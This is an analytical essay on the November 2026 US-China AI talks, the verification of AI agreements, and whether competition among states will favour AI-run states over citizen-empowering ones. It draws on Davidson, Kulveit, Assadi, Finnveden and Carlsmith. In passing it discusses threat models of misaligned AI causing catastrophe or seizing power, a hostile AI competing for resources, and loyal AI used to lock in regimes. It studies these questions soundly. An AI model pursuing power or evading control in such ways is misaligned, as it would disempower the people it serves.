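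玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, describes an ambitious agenda for the November AI talks between China and the United States. The two governments would first have to agree on what counts as a serious risk or loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen to a government that fails to report. Bessent also expected them to compare methods for testing advanced models before release.

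The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Officials were due to hold their dialogue separately on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. It is unclear whether they met that day.

Bessent told CNBC that in Shenzhen the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions. This goes further than Joe Biden and Xi's agreement in November 2024 that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the new agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) China's account of the meeting mentions human control of AI in general but no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Trump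 told NBC that he and Xi both wanted at least minimal safeguards. When asked what these would be, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*.

Competition continued alongside the talks. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to AI technology. The new rules cover Chinese organisations that rent advanced chips in data centres abroad. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China threatened countermeasures. In Shenzhen, Trump rejected any international regulation that would "control or stifle" the technology.

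These statements are weak evidence of what the governments fear. A minister who says the country must not fall behind may believe it, but the claim also helps to win budgets and defeat regulation that companies dislike. The sacrifices a government makes to act on a fear are better evidence. American chip controls reduce American companies' sales, which suggests that officials take Chinese competition seriously. Yet Washington still licenses sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, which it probably wouldn't do if it thought Chinese AI threatened the country's survival. Chinese buyers have ordered few H200s. In TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Bessent attributes this to China's efforts to build its own chips. That would be consistent with China expecting the United States to cut off supplies, though Bessent is not a neutral source on Chinese motives.

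The stated American aim is usually leadership. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A country can lose its top rank and still survive for centuries. The public record therefore suggests that expected competition over rank shapes AI policy in Washington. It contains little sign that the American or Chinese government expects to be eliminated, or that either has replaced its officials and soldiers on a large scale for that reason.

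### Whether a few leaders could limit the race

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, doubts that competitive pressure is strong enough to make leaders give up their own power. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he responds to Kulveit and colleagues, who expect competition to gradually reduce human influence at every level. He asks for concrete cases in which the incentive to harm human interests is strong, and for an estimate of its strength. When he tries to think of such cases, the pressure does not seem great to him.

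Davidson's argument assumes that developers have largely solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Leaders could then ask truthful AI advisers where the race was heading. Leaders who learned that they would lose control of their own countries would have a strong personal reason to stop. Few people would have to agree, since only a few states and companies lead in AI and governments can regulate the companies. The parties would also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation possible even in a prisoner's dilemma.

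In the second version of the game between Arden and Boral, repetition can make cooperation fairly easy to sustain. If Boral breaks an agreement, it is one unit better off in that round. Arden then automates too, which leaves Boral four units worse off in every later round. Boral therefore has no reason to break the agreement as long as each round has at least a one in five chance of leading to another.

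Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen was their third of 2026, and officials expected a fourth in December. But their relationship may not last as long as the rivalry between their countries. Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem as long as the two of them were in charge, but Trump had only about two years left in office. An agreement that depends on both leaders staying in power has a foreseeable end, which gives each side a reason to prepare for it.

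Davidson refers to dozens of people who control the leading states and companies. Jan Kulveit replies that the person nominally in charge of a large institution is often closer to its servant. He expects governments to build AI that serves the institution's interests. Officials might then approve whatever the AI proposed, much as the British tax authority collects revenue in the king's name although he has almost no say in it. A government could instead build AI that obeyed the president personally, but that would turn a republic into a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects the state and its citizens to resist it.

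Davidson asks why officials would not see this coming and change the AI's goals. Another participant objects that British kings were forced to give up power. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I and drove out James II, and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew what had happened to their predecessors. On that reading, British history is a better analogy for a violent takeover than for a gradual one.

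The objection is fair, but Kulveit's point about institutions matters even if leaders never become figureheads, because a race can continue if leaders do not fully control the people who compete on their behalf. The American chip restrictions may be an example. NDTV quotes the economist Alicia García Herrero as saying that officials in Beijing blame divisions within the Trump administration for the latest measures. If she is right, the American and Chinese presidents did not stop their governments from escalating, even though they were on excellent terms.

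Davidson also builds the best case he can against his own view. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs, so hundreds of senior people would have to agree. Many of them would hold ideologies that justified what they were already doing, and would prefer AI advisers that flattered them. Some would refuse even a bargain that benefited both sides because they thought the other side had behaved unforgivably, as has happened between Israel and the Palestinians and between Russia and Ukraine. Davidson finds this story coherent and more convincing than he expected, but he still thinks it is unlikely to happen on a scale that would disempower everyone. He thinks that outcome is about ten times less likely, if alignment is solved, than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

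Which people keep power matters a great deal to citizens. Davidson accepts that states may stop serving their populations once they no longer need people's work, and that a small group of officials and owners could end up in control. An agreement between leaders might prevent a race that threatened them without helping anyone else. Two governments could promise to keep humans in command of their armies and still use AI to prevent soldiers and voters from challenging those in command.

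### Checking that a rival keeps its word

An agreement on AI would also need some way to detect cheating. Davidson describes a circular problem with using AI to do this. To confirm that another country's AI will keep a commitment, one country's AI would need to inspect that system's code and all its training data for anything false or hidden. The other country would refuse because the inspecting AI might send its secrets home. Each system would have to pass inspection before it could be trusted to inspect the other.

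Arms control has worked best with objects that inspectors can count. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors visit their bases. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until tens of thousands of people worked on it.

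Limits on large data centres would be closer to the missile treaty, because the buildings are big and use a lot of electricity. The promise that humans will always take part in military decisions is closer to the biological weapons treaty. A software update could remove the human from the process within minutes, and an outside inspector could not tell whether an officer was weighing each recommendation or just clicking to approve it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warned in the VOA report that commanders under wartime pressure could start relying on whatever the machine recommends. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance or which decisions the promise covers.

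Verification need not be perfect to deter cheating. Suppose that, in the repeated game, cheating carries no penalty until the other side detects it. If each round has a 90 per cent chance of leading to another, a 3 per cent chance of detection per round is enough to make cheating worse than complying. If the chance of another round is 50 per cent, the chance of detection has to be 25 per cent. These figures assume that a cheat cannot win the whole contest before anyone notices. If a few months of secret progress could produce a decisive lead, the threat of later retaliation would do little to deter cheating, and governments would want much stronger checks.

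When both sides would rather hold back, even modest reassurance could make a difference. In the first version of the game, Boral automates if it thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Arden will automate, but holds back if it thinks the chance is 28 per cent. Arden could lower that estimate without disarming or giving up any technology, for example by inviting observers to exercises or explaining an accident before Boral mistook it for an attack. The two governments could use the incident channel they agreed in September for such explanations, even though it does not limit either side's AI. Reassurance could not remove the pressure to automate if human-run states were already dying at a high rate.

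Reassurance works better before a government has built a programme in response to its fear. The Manhattan Project lost its original purpose when the Allies learned that Germany had no atomic bomb, but it continued. By then it employed more than a hundred thousand people, the war with Japan was still going on, and American officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned at the end of 1944 because there was no German bomb to deter, and he is the only scientist known to have left the project for that reason.

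## Whether slow selection can still act after the transition

All five steps of the argument from speed are about the transition years. If states keep competing afterwards, elimination has thousands more years to act, so its slowness only delays the result.

### Two worlds that start alike

In two hypothetical worlds, half of the 195 states are A-states on the day the transition ends, meaning that AI does nearly all the state's work and citizens have little influence. The other half are B-states, whose laws keep citizens powerful but make the state somewhat less efficient. In the open world, states keep competing indefinitely, and the annual death rate is 0.001 higher for B-states than for A-states. In the locked world, the states have agreed on a settlement that nobody can undo and that preserves every state in its present form.

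| Years after the transition | B-states' share in the open world | B-states' share in the locked world |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49.8% | 50% |
| 100 | 47.5% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 27% | 50% |
| 2,200 | 10% | 50% |
| 5,300 | 0.5%, or one state | 50% |

Slow elimination is a reason to hurry in the locked world but to be patient in the open one, even though someone living in the first century after the transition could hardly tell the two apart. Suppose people who want B-states to survive can either persuade another tenth of all states to become B-states before the transition ends, or put the same effort into a reform that halves the B-states' disadvantage. In the locked world, persuasion permanently raises the B-states' share to 60 per cent, and the reform has no effect on it. In the open world, persuasion delays the decline by about 400 years, while the reform makes the whole decline take twice as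 long.

These people also have to decide whether they want a settlement. A permanent one would save B-states if they are the weaker form, but if they are the stronger form, it would deprive them of the half of the world that competition would eventually have brought them. With about two state deaths in a decade, these people would have to choose long before anyone could tell from the record which form was stronger.

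The assumption that only the transition counts can hold even if lock-in happens later. If the chance of lock-in is 1 per cent each year, the average wait is a century, in which the B-states' share falls by only 2.5 percentage points. The chance that competition stays open for 2,200 years is then less than one in a billion. With a yearly chance of 0.1 per cent, it is about one in nine. Elimination therefore matters in the long run only if lock-in is very unlikely in any given century, and nobody has a reliable estimate of that probability.

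### Assadi's three conditions

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi argues that competition could still determine the long-run future. He defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition pushes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is farming. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Farming took about three thousand years to spread from Greece to Britain, which is comparable to the time elimination would need at the modern death rate. Some hunter-gatherers died, while others moved away or took up farming, so the example mixes elimination with pressure to adopt the winners' methods.

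Assadi accepts that choice and imitation seem to shape the modern world more than selection does. For instance, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although he thinks looser nuclear rules would make those countries more competitive. But he argues that this freedom may not last. If a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, incomes must eventually stop growing, and population growth could then push them back to subsistence. People struggling to survive could do little that competition did not reward. Birth rates in rich countries make this seem remote, but Assadi also considers future digital minds, which might copy themselves easily.

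Assadi's other reason is technology, which he thinks now changes too fast for any institution to complete a "selective sweep", the biological term for an advantageous variant spreading through a whole population. An institution that succeeds at one level of technology may fail at the next. If technological change slows or stops, sweeps could resume. Elimination is slow, which supports him on this, but he doesn't establish that separate states will still exist when technology settles down.

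He identifies three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many actors, and a strong advantage for defence.

A world government could ban practices that nobody wants but that bring a competitive advantage. With no rival states, it would also end elimination among states. Political units have become much larger over history, which makes a world government seem more attainable, but no state has ever ruled the whole world. Existing global bodies cannot use force. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, can withhold help with civilian nuclear power from a country that seeks a bomb, but it can't compel that country to stop. Assadi warns against considering only the institutions that exist today. Someone in the year 600 who asked which state might unite the Middle East and North Africa would have thought of Persia and Byzantium,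 and would have missed the rise of Islam.

Even a very durable world government might not end competition among states permanently. If it lasted a million years and then broke up, most of the remaining future would still be open to competition. A world government could also be worse than the competition it replaced. Assadi cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind any rival, and that its subjects would have no freer country to compare it with.

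Coordination can work without a world government, as it did among Alanya's fishers and in the international campaign against ozone-depleting chemicals. To coordinate on the form of their own institutions, states would have to overcome, for centuries, the secrecy and broken promises that already trouble AI agreements. Assadi discusses two measures that could help. Governments could deposit large sums that they would lose if they broke a treaty, or rivals could jointly build "treaty bots", machines that enforce an agreement on both of them.

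A programming contest in 2015 shows how a joint project of this kind could go wrong. Contestants had to write nuclear warhead inspection software that looked sound to expert judges but could be made to give false results. The winning program could certify an object containing very little nuclear material as a real warhead. A country could have used it to get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

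But coordination doesn't have to be perfect to hold back a process as slow as elimination. If an agreement lapsed for fifty years in the open world, the B-states' share would fall from 50 to about 48.8 per cent. If the agreement suspended elimination nine years in every ten, their share would take about 22,000 years to fall to 10 per cent. The second condition is therefore easier to meet than Assadi's strict wording suggests, provided no state gains a decisive advantage during a lapse.

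A strong advantage for defence would let a state ignore its rivals without being conquered. Assadi's example is the people of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, who remained hunter-gatherers because farmers could not easily reach them. That protection proved weak after Britain founded a lasting colony there in 1858, and disease and violence reduced the Great Andamanese from several thousand people to a few dozen. The people of North Sentinel Island still live by hunting and gathering, but they now depend partly on the restraint of India, a much stronger state, which forbids outsiders to land.

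Defence might become easier again in space. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that the owners of a star system could surround it with dust, which would destroy attackers arriving at close to the speed of light. States on Earth have no such barrier, although nuclear weapons partly replace it for a few of them. Even with secure borders, a slow-growing state would hold a shrinking share of world power.

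Assadi uses the three conditions to set a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future. The bound is the probability of no world government, times the probability of no strong coordination given that, times the probability of no strong defensive advantage given both. If each of these is 70 per cent, the bound is 34 per cent. To get below 5 per cent, someone would have to put each at about 37 per cent or less, or be very confident that one particular condition will be met. Assadi doesn't recommend any numbers, but argues that dismissing an evolutionary future requires confidence about at least one of the conditions.

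The formula gives a lower bound only if an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions fail, which Assadi assumes but does not prove. States might keep changing form so often that elimination never progresses, or new technology might keep changing which form is stronger. If an evolutionary future were only 50 per cent likely when all three fail, the figure of 34 per cent would drop to 17 per cent. The formula also leaves out the chance that humanity dies out or AI seizes power first, which Assadi adjusts for separately.

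### How a settlement could last

Past settlements have decayed because the people who made them died and their successors wanted something else. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that AGI could remove this cause of change. An institution could store a detailed record of its goals in many places and correct any copying errors. AI systems that understood those goals and did not age could enforce them, and the institution could restore an earlier version of any system that began to drift. The paper concludes that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue the same goals for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

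MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how governments might use these abilities. A regime could keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies of one perfectly loyal model. Two rivals could bind their automated armies to a treaty that stayed in force even if both later regretted it. A country that outgrew all others could become a world government in practice, and its constitution might last a very long time because no outside competitor could threaten it.

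These writers argue that such a settlement would be technically possible, assuming that developers can make AI pursue the goals it is given. That doesn't make it likely, because enough powerful people would have to agree on it or one group would have to impose it. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century, calls lock-in a weak point in his own case. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he describes his earlier treatment as "pretty hand-wavy" and says that no in-depth technical report supported it. Finnveden and his co-authors make the technical part of the case much stronger, but they give little reason to expect lock-in within any particular decade.

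If every government used loyal AI to fix its own form permanently, selection among states could become more effective. States often change form, which undoes most of what elimination achieves. Without those changes, elimination could raise the share of A-states from 50 to 90 per cent in about 2,200 years. To stop selection, governments would also have to protect one another's existence or put an end to separate states.

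### Whether states that serve people must lose

If competition stays open, B-states will disappear only if they really are weaker. In a July 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked a more general version of this question, whether good values can survive competition in the very long run. He expects human labour to become uncompetitive once AI can do nearly everything more cheaply, but he separates the labour from the values that direct it. A parent can hire a guard to protect a child, and the guard's work serves the parent's values. In the same way, very capable AI systems might compete on behalf of people who no longer could.

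The hopeful side of this argument depends on the strategy-stealing assumption, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano set out in 2019. Suppose people with good values control 99 per cent of all resources and a hostile AI controls 1 per cent. The people can split their resources into 99 shares, each as large as the AI's, and use each share to copy whatever the AI does to gain influence. On average, they should keep their 99 per cent. This works only if their own AI is as capable as the hostile one and does what they want.

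Carlsmith thinks the assumption may well be false, even if developers solve alignment. His main example is an actor that values only growth, which he compares to a locust. Most actors want resources so they can do something with them, but this one will burn everything it has to expand slightly faster. An ordinary arms race wastes every participant's resources, so they all have a reason to agree to stop. The locust wants the expansion itself, so others have nothing to offer it in exchange for restraint.

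Among states, this difference could act faster than elimination. Suppose two states start with equal output and can each earn a 10 per cent return on what they reinvest. The A-state reinvests all its surplus and grows by 10 per cent a year. The B-state spends a fifth of its surplus on its citizens and grows by 8 per cent. After about 120 years, the A-state produces 90 per cent of their combined output, although neither has attacked the other. The B-state could copy its rival's strategy by making its citizens wait, but citizens who die before the spending begins get nothing from it.

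Carlsmith lists other weaknesses that would affect B-states. A government may refuse to lie or use tyranny even when doing so would help it win. It has to protect fragile human bodies, which an enemy can threaten. Less careful rivals may gain by acting before they have thought about the consequences. He adds that the success of liberal countries over roughly the past century is thin evidence about which political systems are strongest.

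Carlsmith shows that these failures are possible, but he does not estimate their size. When pressed, he conceded that it was "a little cheat-sy" to choose from all possible value systems the one that good values would lose to. Real competition might never produce an actor like the locust. Bad values can also lose, because a cruel or reckless state may be easier to unite against. Carlsmith still concludes that the best futures would probably require considerable limits on competition. He finds this frightening, since whoever enforced the limits could become a tyrant or end growth and discovery.

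Even if the assumption were true, it would protect values but not necessarily forms of state. A B-state could automate its army, courts and ministries and still spend the proceeds on its citizens. The citizens might live well, but they would depend on the goodwill of a government that no longer needed them. If the purpose of a B-state is to keep power in its citizens' hands, a B-state that copied an A-state completely would become one.

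### Which states are left to compete

The transition could also leave fewer powers competing afterwards. If only four independent powers were left, one would die about every 250 years at the modern death rate, instead of about every five years. Chance would also matter more. In biologists' standard model of drift, if half of the powers start with each form and B-powers die 10 per cent more often, form A would almost certainly take over among 195 powers, but among four it would take over only about 55 per cent of the time.

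The claim that the transition will leave so few powers is an assumption. It would hold if one country or alliance outgrew or subdued the others, but nobody has shown that this is likely. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue only that explosive growth could concentrate power in very few hands. A few large powers might also agree on a permanent settlement more easily than 195 states would, and that would end selection altogether.

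Later competition can select only among the forms of state that survive the transition, however many states there are. Elimination multiplies the ratio of one form to another, so a form that has vanished stays at zero, no matter how strong it would have been. If one B-state survived among 194 A-states, and B-states were stronger by 0.001 a year, they would need about 5,300 years to make up half of the total. If no B-state survived, someone would have to reinvent the form.

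People have sometimes revived lost forms of government. Macedonia ended Athenian democracy in 322 BC, and more than two thousand years later American and French revolutionaries studied the ancient republics when they designed new ones. But citizens of an A-state might know the same history and still be unable to raise armies or refuse to pay taxes, as those revolutionaries could.

The wish to revive a lost form could fade too. Assadi points out that competition can change what the competitors value. If they later become able to stop competing and choose their future, they will choose it with those changed values. This could happen if every government copied the first A-state within a few decades. Their successors might be free to restore citizens' power but see no reason to, because they grew up without it.
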